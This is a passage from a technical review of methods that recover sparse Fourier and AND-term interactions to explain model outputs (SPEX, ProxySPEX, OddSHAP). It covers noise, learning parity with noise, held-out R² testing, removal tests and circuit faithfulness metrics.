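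*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) turns this argument into a near-complete rule for when single greedy trees succeed on uniform binary inputs with many features, of which only a few matter. With some exceptions, they succeed only if the feature sets with non-zero coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature to those before it. The finding that trees fail without such an ordering also applies to random forests and ensembles grown by other greedy splitting rules.

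This condition is weaker than the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measured. The sets {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2,3} satisfy it without any pairs, because a tree can split on the three features for their separate effects and then capture their three-way interaction. An interaction may be missed when several of its features have no other noticeable effect.

Butler and colleagues simulated both situations. They drew ten random sets of five features and assigned random coefficients between −1 and 1, either to these sets and all their subsets (the "complete hierarchy") or to the ten full sets only (the "peak" function). They then compared boosted trees with a LASSO, a random forest and a neural network, using several different numbers of masks. The boosted trees did far better than the other models on the hierarchy but did badly on the peak function, which Butler and colleagues list as a limitation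 of the method.

The success on the hierarchy is limited evidence of high-order recovery, because trees that missed all ten five-way terms could still reach an R² of 0.97. A set of five has 31 non-empty subsets, so the five-way terms hold only about 3% of the variance on average. The peak function, by contrast, is nearly ideal for SPEX because it has ten coefficients, no tail and no terms above order five.

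A real network might combine a hierarchical part that the trees fit well with a few isolated high-order terms that they miss. The R² could then be 0.8 or 0.9, and the list of interactions would not reveal the missing terms.

### Learning parity with noise

Replacing the trees with a better learner may not help, because finding an isolated high-order interaction from random masks is a well-known hard problem called learning parity with noise. The learner has to find a hidden set of features from random masks, each labeled by whether it keeps an odd or even number of features from that set. A fixed fraction of the labels are wrong.

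Without wrong labels this is easy, because each mask gives one linear equation and slightly more than n equations determine the answer by elimination. But elimination adds equations together, which also combines their errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is right only 50.3% of the time. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* limits this error by drawing so many examples that it can combine far fewer equations at a time. For a parity over k positions, it needs 2^O(k/log k) examples and steps, which is only modestly better than trying all 2^k sets.

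Knowing that the hidden set is small helps, but not enough for long inputs. With 5% of labels wrong, 1,000 random masks would be enough to identify a hidden set of six among a thousand features, since its estimated coefficient would be near 0.9 and the largest for any wrong set near 0.26. But there are about 1.4 × 10^15 sets of six, and checking them all would take far too long. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) treats roughly "n choose k/2" steps, here 166 million, as the barrier at a constant noise rate, and gets below it only when there is less noise.

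Even learning how many features are involved is hard. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) proves that an efficient algorithm for estimating that number from noisy random examples would yield an efficient algorithm for finding the features themselves. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) proves that, with n features, a learner needs either memory on the order of n² bits or exponentially many examples. For 1,000 features, n² is only a million bits, so computing time is the practical obstacle.

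The difficulty disappears when the masks can be chosen freely. One can query a starting mask, then query it again with each feature flipped in turn. Without noise, the parity changes exactly when the flipped feature belongs to the hidden set, so 1,001 queries identify the set among 1,000 features. With 5% of labels wrong, each comparison is right about 90% of the time. Repeating the procedure from 15 random starting masks and taking a majority vote for each feature finds the set with a probability of about 98%. That takes 15,015 queries and almost no computation, regardless of the set's size.

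SPEX uses shifts to apply the same idea within each bin. When it recovers one interaction, all the others have the same effect as the wrong labels. Random masks therefore avoid the risk of aliasing, but recovery then depends on lower-order clues or exhaustive search.

### Correcting the trees' errors

The interactions that trees do find can also be wrong. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* points out that fitted trees may not match the model even after the model has been queried on all 2^n masks. Its method, ProxySHAP, computes interaction scores from the trees and can then add a correction, which estimates the same scores for the residual (the difference between the model and the trees) by reusing every queried mask for every set.

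The correction removes bias but adds variance. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the paper's bound on that variance grows like n^(k−1)/N. With 100 features, the bound is 100 times as large for triples as for pairs. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction helped with pairs on inputs of up to 90 features, given enough masks. For triples, it made the estimates worse above about 30 features, even with many masks. The paper recommends the correction mainly below 30 features, or when N is much larger than n^(k−1).

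The correction also assigns a non-zero score to nearly every candidate set, including all those the trees left out. Its standard error would match that of a direct estimate from the residual if it were applied to Fourier coefficients under uniform masks. With 0.4 of the variance unexplained and 5,000 masks, that standard error is again 0.009, so coefficients that arise only by chance would reappear.

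ProxySPEX's truncation causes a further error. The implementation in the ProxySHAP comparison keeps the fewest coefficients that hold 95% of the trees' energy. Losing the other 5% barely affects R², but interaction scores that add up many small coefficients can lose much more. On the COIL2000 dataset, raising the cut-off to 99.9% still discarded over 48% of the coefficients and hardly improved the scores. Adding more trees improved ProxySHAP but did little for ProxySPEX.

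Fumagalli and colleagues measured how much the choice of estimator matters. Shapley values depend only on odd-order coefficients, so their method, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees only to choose promising odd-order sets. It then estimates the coefficients by a separate regression on complementary pairs of masks. The table gives each method's mean squared error in the Shapley values, divided by the error of a regression without interactions, at about 100 masks per feature:

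| Model explained | Features | Trees alone | Trees with correction | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| House prices | 15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Cancer | 30 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Health survey | 79 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

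On seven of the eight models, the uncorrected trees did worse than a regression that ignored interactions. Six of the eight models were boosted trees, which should have suited the method. The correction reduced the error every time, by a factor of 1.4 to 12.

OddSHAP's results suggest that the trees are better at finding sets than at estimating coefficients. On the cancer data, keeping the sets the trees found and re-estimating the values cut the error by a factor of 100. This supports using ProxySPEX's optional refit, although a refit cannot recover a set the trees missed. However, the error was measured on single-feature scores, which a method can get right while still listing some false interactions.

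Re-estimation also stops helping when the regression has too many terms. With 10,000 masks, about 1,000 terms cut the error at least sixfold compared with no interactions, but Fumagalli and colleagues found that 5,000 terms overfitted and reversed the gains. Each complementary pair of masks provides only one equation for the odd-order terms, so with 5,000 terms the regression had as many unknowns as equations.

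## Noise in the model's outputs

Merged bins, chance findings and badly fitted trees cause errors even when the model always returns the same number for the same mask. Many set-ups don't. The measured output is then

$$y(m)=f(m)+w$$

where f(m) is the average over many repeats and w is noise, which takes a new value on every query. Tail energy belongs to f, so querying the same mask again returns the same contribution from it. Averaging repeats therefore reduces noise but leaves tail energy as it was.

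### Sources of noise

Sampling text from the model is the largest source of noise in many experiments. Suppose an analyst samples one answer per mask and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the score has a noise variance of p(1 − p). When p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over random masks, f, which equals p here, has a variance of 1/12, while the noise has an average variance of 1/6, twice as much. Kang and colleagues avoid this noise by scoring a fixed answer.

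Training adds noise when the features are training examples. Butler and colleagues train a network on the examples kept, then define f as the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit of any wrong class. Two networks trained on the same examples give different values of f if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order.

Even without deliberate randomness, a model's outputs can vary slightly for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends a little on the order of its terms. That order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. The effect on a logit is usually tiny, but it can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

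Other errors look random but repeat exactly. Kang and colleagues ran their question-answering model at 8-bit precision, which changes the outputs in the same way each time, so the effect is part of f. Fixing the random seed makes sampled answers repeat too, but the answer for each mask is still an arbitrary draw, so the noise remains in f as tail energy.

A small question set has a similar effect. The attention-head study measured accuracy on 120 questions, which estimates accuracy on the wider task with a standard error of up to 0.046. Every mask gets the same 120 questions, so a repeated query returns the same accuracy, apart from near-ties. Some of the error is equal on all masks and only shifts the average. The rest can create interactions that would disappear with another 120 questions, and only a second question set can identify them. If the analyst drew new questions for each query,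 all of the error would become noise.

### Noise in a Fourier bin

Li and colleagues model noise as an independent Gaussian error on each mask's output, with variance σ². These errors, one per mask, are themselves a function of the mask and have their own Fourier coefficients W(S). The reading of a bin becomes

$$U_P(j)=\sum_{S\ \text{in bin}\ j}(-1)^{|S\cap P|}\big(F(S)+W(S)\big)$$

The noise coefficients fall into the same bins as the model's coefficients and change sign under the same shifts. Each reading averages 2^b outputs, so its noise variance is σ²/2^b, which is the tail-energy formula with σ² in place of E. With 256 bins, each reading has a standard deviation of 0.034 whether the tail energy is 0.3 with no noise or 0.1 with a noise variance of 0.2.

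If a run queries each mask only once, its outputs can't distinguish noise from a denser spectrum without further assumptions, because some noiseless function with a denser spectrum would produce exactly the same outputs. The SPEX decoder doesn't distinguish them either. It treats all coefficients in a bin other than the one it is decoding as noise, and Kang and colleagues say they don't understand how that noise behaves in practice.

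Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ratio of the function's energy to the noise variance, noise increases the number of queries needed for recovery by only a constant factor. If the energy is split equally among K coefficients, each coefficient's share falls as 1/K. The noise in each bin falls at the same rate if the number of bins grows in proportion to K. The theorem assumes an exactly sparse spectrum with coefficients at random positions, so it doesn't cover a model with both noise and a dense tail.

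Noise and tail energy also add up in a regression. Suppose an analyst has N queries and uses r of them on each mask. With E for the energy outside the fitted sets, the variance of an estimated coefficient is about

$$\frac{E+\sigma^2/r}{N/r}=\frac{rE+\sigma^2}{N}$$

With E = 0.3, σ² = 0.2 and 5,000 queries, the standard error is 0.010 if every mask is new and 0.017 if each mask is queried four times. New masks therefore give better coefficient estimates than repeats whenever there is a tail. A small sample of repeats is enough to measure the noise.

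### Repeated queries and the R² ceiling

1. Draw R random masks from the distribution used for testing, and query each one twice. Use separate batches and different seeds, and switch off any cache that would return the earlier answer.

2. Estimate the noise variance from the differences between the two outputs:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{2R}\sum_m\big(y_1(m)-y_2(m)\big)^2$$

The value f(m) cancels in each difference, and the difference has twice the noise variance.

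3. Compute the variance of single outputs across the masks and subtract the noise variance. The remainder estimates the variance of f.

4. Calculate the highest R² that any surrogate can be expected to reach on single noisy outputs from held-out masks:

$$R^2_{\max}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\sigma^2}$$

Even a surrogate equal to f cannot predict the noise. If f has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.2, the maximum R² is 1/1.2, or 0.83, so a measured R² of 0.80 would be close to that maximum. For the sampled right-or-wrong answers above, the maximum is 0.33. Averaging ten samples per mask would raise it to 0.83.

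Dividing the measured R² by the ceiling estimates the surrogate's R² on f itself. If the measured value is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.83, the surrogate explains 72% of the variance of f. With the variance of f scaled to 1, the noisy outputs have variance 1.2, and the surrogate leaves 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 of it unexplained. Noise accounts for 0.20 of that and error in the surrogate for the other 0.28. The surrogate's error includes both tail energy and errors in the listed coefficients, so the tail energy is at most 0.28. The division works only on held-out masks, because a surrogate partly fits the noise in its own training data and can score above the ceiling there.

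If the noise is Gaussian, 200 pairs are enough to estimate its variance to within about 10%, which puts the ceiling in the example between 0.82 and 0.85. If the noise includes rare large errors, such as an occasional failed generation, the estimate requires more pairs.

Noise can also differ from mask to mask. A right-or-wrong score is noisiest where the model is about equally likely to be right or wrong, which may be on half-masked prompts rather than the original. The average over random masks still gives the correct ceiling, but an analyst who wants to explain the unmasked prompt should repeat that query separately.

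### Why AND terms amplify noise

An AND weight of order k is a signed sum of 2^k outputs, so independent noise with standard deviation σ in each output gives the weight a standard deviation of 2^(k/2) σ. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which reduces the noise. The table compares the weight of an AND term on k features with the Fourier coefficient of the same set, using σ = 0.1. Both are computed from the same outputs, with all other features removed.

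| Order | Outputs | Noise in the AND weight | Noise in the Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.57 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.003 |

Reducing the 3.2 to 0.1 would take 1,024 repeats of each of the 1,024 masks, about a million queries.

A noiseless model can have the same problem. If f contains small irregular variations with a standard deviation of 0.1, spread evenly over the spectrum, the Möbius formula amplifies them just as much. Repeating the queries doesn't help, because the variations are part of f.

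The amplification occurs because AND terms on nested sets are hard to tell apart. An AND of nine features and an AND of those nine plus a tenth differ only when the mask keeps the nine and removes the tenth, which happens once in 1,024 queries under uniform masks. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, describe how masks that keep more features separate the terms more often but also increase their overlap. If each mask keeps 90% of the features, about one mask in 26 separates the two terms, but their normalised overlap rises from 0.71 under uniform masks to 0.95, so small errors can easily shift weight from one to the other. The paper also shows that, for random masks that keep the overlap low, the number of masks needed grows exponentially with the order.

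### The sparse Möbius transform under noise

In the 2024 Möbius paper, Kang and colleagues nevertheless prove that a version of their algorithm tolerates noise. For K AND terms of at most t features each, it recovers every term with a probability that approaches 1 as K grows, using on the order of K t log n queries. That is the same growth rate as without noise. The theorem assumes that:

- the terms are at random positions among the sets of up to t features, and all other weights are exactly zero;
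- all the non-zero weights have the same absolute value;
- t grows no faster than about n^0.41, and K no faster than a power of n;
- each bin sum contains independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, at a fixed ratio to the size of the weights.

The last assumption ignores how the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Kang and colleagues' algorithm sorts coefficients into 2^b bins, as SPEX does, but it computes the bin sums by applying a small Möbius transform to 2^b model outputs. With b = 8, one bin uses a single output while another adds and subtracts all 256, so independent noise on the outputs would be 16 times as large in the second bin as in the first. Larger K requires more bins, so the worst bin would get noisier as K grew. Kang and colleagues introduce the noise to represent small non-zero coefficients, which are simply added together in each bin, so their assumption is more reasonable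 for those coefficients than for errors in the model's outputs.

They also simulated the noisy version on functions with 500 features and 500 AND terms, for several maximum orders. They plotted R² against the signal-to-noise ratio over ten runs and conclude that the algorithm performs well under noise. The weights varied between −1 and 1, which relaxed the equal-size assumption. The design used 1,000 group tests, each requiring another copy of the base masks. With three groups of 256 bins, it would need about 770,000 queries.

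The five people who wrote the Möbius paper also wrote the SPEX paper, with two others. Kang and colleagues later judged that the algorithm fails in practice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that noise enters after the step that would amplify it, but it does mean that the theorem and the simulation are poor grounds for using the algorithm on a language model.

### Converting a Fourier surrogate to AND terms

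SPEX recovers parity terms first, and Kang and colleagues point out that computing AND terms from the surrogate is then straightforward. However, the factor of (−2)^|T| in the Möbius formula used for this conversion also multiplies any errors in the parity terms.

An error of 0.01 in one fifth-order coefficient changes the AND weight of the same five features by 0.32. It also changes the weight of each subset of four by 0.16, each subset of three by 0.08 and each pair by 0.04. If the list contains several sets that include T, the errors in their coefficients add up in T's AND weight. For a single feature that appears in 20 listed interactions, independent errors of 0.01 in its own coefficient and those of the 20 interactions give its AND weight a standard error of about 0.09.

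An AND of five features with a weight of 1 has Fourier coefficients of 1/32, or about 0.03. An error of 0.01 in a coefficient is about a third of its value, and converting to AND weights makes this existing relative error visible. At order ten, the coefficients are about 0.001, and the same error of 0.01 becomes an error of about 10 in the AND weight. A surrogate can therefore have a high R² on random masks while its high-order AND weights are meaningless.

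Recovering the Fourier coefficients first still helps, because only the errors of listed sets enter the sum, and each estimate averages over many masks. An analyst who reports AND weights should give each one a standard error, calculated after the conversion. If all the listed coefficients have independent errors of standard deviation s, and c listed sets contain T (counting T itself), that standard error is 2^|T| × s × √c. This standard error covers sampling error and noise, but not interactions missing from the list.

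### Exact outputs in the adaptive algorithms

Erginbas and colleagues' two 2026 algorithms recover AND terms by choosing later masks based on earlier outputs. Both assume noise-free outputs. They start with all possible terms in one bin, split it repeatedly, and drop a bin only when its sum is exactly zero. With Gaussian noise, an empty bin's sum is almost never zero, so the algorithms would keep splitting empty bins, and the number of bins could double at every step. A dense tail would have the same effect even without noise.

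A cut-off above zero would limit the splitting, but the analyst would have to know the noise level to set it, and it would discard bins whose weights are small or partly cancel. Errors also build up during the search, because after each split the algorithms compute the sum of one half from new queries and subtract it to get the other half. A bin produced by ten subtractions in a row contains the noise of at least eleven queries, about 3.3 times the noise of one.

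Erginbas and colleagues tested the more query-efficient algorithm on networks built from digital circuits and metabolic reactions, where each query returns an exact count of connections. Rounding could remove small errors in these counts, but it can't correct a logit, which isn't restricted to whole numbers. The researchers list noise as an open question and suggest adapting noise-tolerant group testing, particularly for the algorithm that fixes its tests in advance.

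## Testing a recovered function on held-out masks

Testing a recovered function on new masks can reveal many of the errors that the masks used for the recovery can't, because the method fitted the function's coefficients to those original masks.

1. Finish the surrogate, including any truncation or refit, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Draw N new masks, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and query the model on them.
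3. Compute R² on these masks. If the outputs are noisy, compare it with the noise ceiling instead of with 1.
4. Resample the N masks with replacement about 1,000 times and recompute R² each time. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.
5. Repeat this for every input whose interactions will be reported.

With only ten features, it is simpler to query all 1,024 masks and compute R² exactly.

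If the outputs and errors are roughly Gaussian, the standard error of R² over N test masks is about 2R(1 − R²)/√N. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per input, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.01 at an R² of 0.7. Butler and colleagues used 1,000, which widens the interval to about ±0.03.

### What 1 − R² adds up

By Parseval's identity, the surrogate's mean squared error is the sum of its squared coefficient errors. For any set outside the list K, F̂(S) is zero, so

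$$1-R^2=\frac{\sum_{S\notin K}F(S)^2+\sum_{S\in K}\left(F(S)-\hat F(S)\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The first sum is the energy of the missed coefficients, and the second is the squared error of the recovered ones. In the earlier merged bin, the missed coefficient contributes 0.09 and the inflated one 0.0225, so a refit can remove only a fifth of the error.

Test masks can also separate the two sums. Multiplying the surrogate's error on each mask by a listed set's parity function and averaging over the masks gives an estimate of F(S) − F̂(S), with a squared standard error of about the residual variance divided by N. Squaring each estimate, subtracting its squared standard error and adding up the results over the list gives an estimate of the total squared error in the listed coefficients. The remaining residual variance is missed energy or noise.

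Butler and colleagues write that high faithfulness implies accurate coefficients. The formula limits the error in each coefficient to √((1 − R²)Var(f)), but that limit is still 0.32 when the variance is 1 and R² is 0.9. A single missing interaction could therefore account for a tenth of the variance. Many tiny coefficient errors can also add up to a large error on a particular mask.

### Why the test masks must be new

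In the earlier three-word recovery, every mask keeps or removes "never" and "fails" together. The surrogate 3 − 2χ_never − χ_impress fits all four such masks exactly, so its R² on them is 1. On all eight possible masks, its mean squared error is 13 and the variance is 9.75, so its true R² is −0.33.

Random masks don't solve this problem if the analyst fits and tests the function on the same ones. Fitting 1,000 irrelevant terms to 5,000 random masks by least squares gives an R² of about 0.2 on those masks and about −0.25 on new ones.

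Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, has a theory of such tests. Ward (2008), in *Compressed Sensing with Cross Validation*, proves that r held-out measurements can estimate the recovery errors of p candidate solutions at once, where

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{p}{2\xi}$$

Here ε is the relative accuracy, ξ is the allowed chance of failure, and C can be 8 for measurements with random signs. However many coefficients are unknown, testing one candidate to 10% accuracy with a 5% chance of failure takes 1,843 measurements. Testing 18 candidates, the number of tree settings that Butler and colleagues list for ProxySPEX, takes 4,155.

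The held-out measurements must be independent of the candidates. Ward points out that some decoders fit their own measurements exactly, so the residual on those measurements is zero no matter how wrong the solution is.

The guarantee does not carry over fully to masks, because Ward's measurements add up the unknowns with independent random signs, whereas the signs a mask gives to different feature sets are linked. For example, the sign of {1,2} is the product of the signs of {1} and {2}. The held-out squared error is still correct on average, but the surrogate's errors can cancel on almost every mask and add up on a few. *New and improved Johnson-Lindenstrauss embeddings via the Restricted Isometry Property* (2010) extends the method to many kinds of measurement, provided the signs of their columns are randomised. With masks, that would mean giving each of the model's Fourier coefficients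 an independent random sign, which an analyst can't do.

Tuning also needs data separate from the test masks, because the best test score among many settings is partly due to luck. Five-fold cross-validation on the recovery masks is a reasonable way to choose a penalty or tree depth, with the test masks kept for the final score. *Freedom through Imperfection* (2009) notes that its theory covers a single held-out set and that K-fold cross-validation still needed analysis for compressed sensing.

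Comparing two surrogates is a different task from estimating the error of one, and *Cross Validation in Compressive Sensing and its Application of OMP-CV Algorithm* (2016) analyses the two separately. It helps to score both surrogates on the same test masks and compute an interval for the difference between their scores, because much of the sampling error then cancels.

### A score of 0.976 and an error of 5

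Suppose f has a linear part with variance 1, plus a term of size 5 that is active only when the mask keeps all of ten other features. That term is active on one random mask in 1,024, so its variance is

$$25\times\frac{1}{1{,}024}\times\frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}\approx 0.024$$

A surrogate that has the correct average and linear part but omits this term has an R² of 1 − 0.024/1.024, or 0.976, yet its prediction for the unmasked input is off by about 5.

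The ten-feature term has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each only about 0.005 in size, so the surrogate has every coefficient nearly right. On the unmasked input, however, the missing contributions have the same sign, so they add up.

The measured R² may be higher than 0.976. With 1,000 test masks, there is a 38% chance that none keeps all ten features, in which case the measured R² is almost exactly 1. Resampling those masks gives an interval of almost zero width, because the sample contains no large errors. With 10,000 masks, about ten will activate the term. If the term needed 15 features instead, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the 10,000 masks activated it.

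Percentiles of the error don't help either. The term is active on slightly less than 0.1% of masks, so even the 99.9th percentile of the absolute error is about 0.005.

Noise can also cause a few huge errors. In *Analyzing Cross Validation In Compressed Sensing*, Gurjarpadhye, Bhatnagar and Rajwade (2021) argue that squared held-out error is a poor guide when measurements contain occasional large errors, and propose using absolute error instead. But here the mean absolute error is only about 0.01, so the missing term is even harder to detect. Querying the worst-predicted masks again is safer, because an error caused by noise will usually change when the query is repeated.

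### Testing near the full input

A good score on uniform masks is mainly evidence about half-empty inputs. The same surrogate does much worse when the masks keep more features:

| Share of features kept | Masks that activate the term | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 35% | −0.44 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 60% | −1.41 | 3.9 |

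The root mean squared error measures the typical size of the errors. It should be reported alongside R², because the variance of f may be very small near the full input, and R² can then be low even when the errors are negligible.

*SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) proves a form of Parseval's identity for any scheme that masks features independently, whatever the rates. When each feature is kept 90% of the time, 1 − R² therefore still adds up missed energy and squared errors, but for a different spectrum, whose terms are defined for that rate. The formula above, which uses F(S), applies only when the rate is 50%.

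Morales also bounds the error that truncation causes in SHAP values, which are Shapley values for a model's features. In the example, the ten-feature term should add about 0.5 to each of its features' SHAP values, but the surrogate gives all ten a value of zero. The bound allows a SHAP error of up to 0.76, although the surrogate's typical error on uniform masks is only 0.16.

The most informative extra query is the unmasked input, which reveals the error of 5. The next step is to remove each feature on its own, which takes 100 queries for 100 features. In the example, removing any one of the ten features in the missing term lowers the output by 5 while the surrogate predicts no change, so these queries also identify those features. They wouldn't find an OR, because removing one redundant feature has no effect, so the analyst should also remove random groups of two, five and ten features.

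Each interaction named as important needs its own test. The test compares the model's outputs with the surrogate's predictions for every combination of the interaction's features, while all other features are kept. This takes four masks for a pair and 32 for a set of five. If an interaction is large under uniform masks but disappears in this test, it may be real without helping to explain the original input.

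### Removal tests

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both test how well a surrogate picks influential features. For a given r, they find the mask m* that removes r features and has the largest predicted change in output. They then query the model on that mask and report

$$\frac{|f(\mathbf 1)-f(m^*)|}{|f(\mathbf 1)|}$$

where **1** is the unmasked input. For a linear surrogate, finding the mask is simple. For SPEX and ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues rewrite the surrogate in AND terms and solve an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each term.

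On inputs with 32–63 features, SPEX was competitive with second-order interaction methods on sentiment and beat every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it beat the methods that score each feature separately. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX's choices changed the output more than the LASSO's. SPEX beat the LASSO only on sentiment, and they attribute its failure to do so on the other tasks to too few training masks.

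These results are evidence that the surrogates find influential features. They don't show that the predicted changes are correct, because the score uses only the actual change. A surrogate that predicts a drop of 10 still scores best if its mask produces a drop of 2 and the other surrogates' masks produce drops of 1. The predicted change is also likely to be too large, because the search picks the mask with the most extreme prediction, which favors masks whose predictions are inflated by error. Reporting the predicted change beside the actual one would show how much they differ.

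Dividing by the original logit also makes the score depend on an arbitrary offset. If removal takes a logit from 2 to −1, the score is 3/2, or 1.5. Adding 10 to the logits of all classes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the score becomes 3/12, or 0.25. The raw change in output, a drop of 3 in both cases, is easier to interpret.

Random removals are a useful baseline. Suppose the linear part in the worked example consists of 90 equal terms, each of which lowers the output by 0.21 when its feature is removed. The surrogate removes five of those features and lowers the output by about 1. A random set of five features includes at least one of the other ten about 42% of the time, and removing such a set lowers the output by at least 5. The best of even a few random sets would therefore probably beat the surrogate's choice, which would show that the surrogate had missed something.

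### A low score with correct interactions

Suppose the total variance is 1, one pair has a coefficient of 0.5, and the remaining 75% of the variance is spread over a very long tail of other terms. A surrogate containing only the average and the pair has an R² of 0.25, but we can still be certain that the pair's coefficient isn't zero. On 1,000 test masks, its standard error is √(0.75/1,000), or 0.027, so an estimate near 0.5 is about 18 standard errors from zero.

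The analyst can re-estimate every listed coefficient in this way. Chance findings are a much smaller problem than in the original search, because the test covers perhaps 100 listed sets instead of 166,750 candidates. The new estimate of a false coefficient should be within a few standard errors of zero.

One bad entry can make R² negative while the others are correct. If the list also includes a false coefficient of 0.6, the squared errors add up to 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11, and R² is −0.11. The individual estimates are then more informative than the overall score. The analyst can report the pair as a real effect under uniform masks, but can't claim that the list explains most of the output.

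### Averages over inputs

Kang and colleagues average R² over the 20 film reviews in each length group. An average of 0.76 could mean that every review scored about 0.76, or that 18 scored 0.84 and two scored zero. R² also has no lower limit. In the same paper, the third-order Shapley–Taylor index, another way of scoring interactions, has an average R² of −710.85 on reviews of 16–31 words. A single review with an R² of about −14,000 could produce that average even if the other 19 scored 1.

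Each explained input therefore needs its own score, and a summary should include the worst score and the median. If a method fails on 10% of inputs, a random sample of 20 will contain no failures about 12% of the time. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates the sample sizes needed for worst-case claims. For example, with 59 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all inputs score no worse than the worst one sampled.

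A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly performs a task. One study compared the outputs of a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small with those of the full model on a million pairs of inputs. The KL divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, so the failures were partly systematic.

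The inputs people most want explained may also be unusual. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that hand-built circuits, and those found by most of the automated methods it tested, often preserve a model's correct answers but not its errors. An analyst who wants to explain mistakes should therefore score the surrogate separately on inputs the model gets wrong.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, similarly ask for worst-case error and separate results for important groups of cases. Yu also co-wrote the SPEX paper. Sanchez and Yu rate the evidence for SPEX as partial in three of their five categories, including basic accuracy and relevance. They rate the other two categories, the stability of explanations and their confirmation by new experiments, as unaddressed.

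### Linear baselines and cut-offs

With uniform masks, the best possible linear surrogate has an R² equal to the share of energy at order one. Comparing this R² with the full surrogate's shows how much the interactions add. If the linear R² is 0.95 and the full surrogate reaches 0.97, the interactions explain 0.02 of the 0.05 that a linear function cannot, or 40%. If the linear R² is 0.30 and the full surrogate reaches 0.51, the interactions explain 0.21 of the remaining 0.70, or 30%, but the surrogate still leaves about half the variance unexplained.

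Beating SHAP values on held-out masks is weak evidence for interactions. SHAP values scored an average R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews in the SPEX experiments, which Kang and colleagues call unsurprising because SHAP values aren't designed to predict outputs on random masks. A LASSO or ridge regression on single features, fitted to the same number of uniform masks, is a fairer baseline. Even this comparison doesn't reveal the ten-feature term in the worked example, because the correct linear function already scores 0.976.

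No single R² cut-off is enough to trust a recovery. A recovered function can score 0.976 and still have a serious error on the original input, or score 0.25 and still include a correctly recovered pair. R² also depends on the size of the features, the value function, the noise and what replaces the removed parts.

Faithfulness scores for circuits also depend on how parts are removed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in the removal method strongly affected the scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits to see whether the more faithful one also agreed better with the model's answers on new prompts. On a task of comparing years, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less well in 4.4% of pairs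 when activations from other prompts replaced the removed signals, and in 53.4% when zeros did. The agreement test also used activations from other prompts, which may have favoured that method, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about experiments that set attention heads to zero.

An analyst can set an error threshold to suit the intended use before seeing the results. For example, someone who wants to predict a logit to within 0.5 with up to five words missing should test the function on held-out masks of that kind and count how often the error exceeds 0.5.

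## Measuring how energy is spread over the spectrum

Five more checks help explain a low held-out score. The table lists what each one requires for a SPEX run on 100 features, assuming the analyst has already queried 10,000 held-out masks.

| Check | What it can reveal | New queries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance | Inflated, false or missing coefficients | 0 | Follows directly from Parseval's identity |
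| Correlated masks | The order of the missing energy | 20,000 | Established formula, proposed use |
| Sparsity estimator | Whether any list of 100 terms could work | A million or more | Proven guarantee, impractical cost |
| Second recovery | Sets that depend on the choice of masks | 31,488 | Proposal |
| Planted interactions | The sizes and orders a method can find | 0 | Proposal |

### The energy balance

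The squared coefficients of the non-empty sets in a list add up to the energy the list is supposed to explain. If the coefficients are correct, this sum can't exceed the variance of f.

1. Compute the variance of the outputs on the held-out masks and subtract the noise variance.
2. Add up the squares of the recovered coefficients, leaving out the empty set.
3. Divide the second number by the first.

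If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the variance estimate from N masks has a relative standard error of √(2/N), which is 4.5% for 1,000 masks and 1.4% for 10,000.

In the three-feature aliasing example, the recovered energy is 0.42 and the variance is 0.34. The ratio is 1.24, so the coefficient must be wrong. After the refit, the recovered energy is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.74. The list now passes the test, but 26% of the energy is missing.

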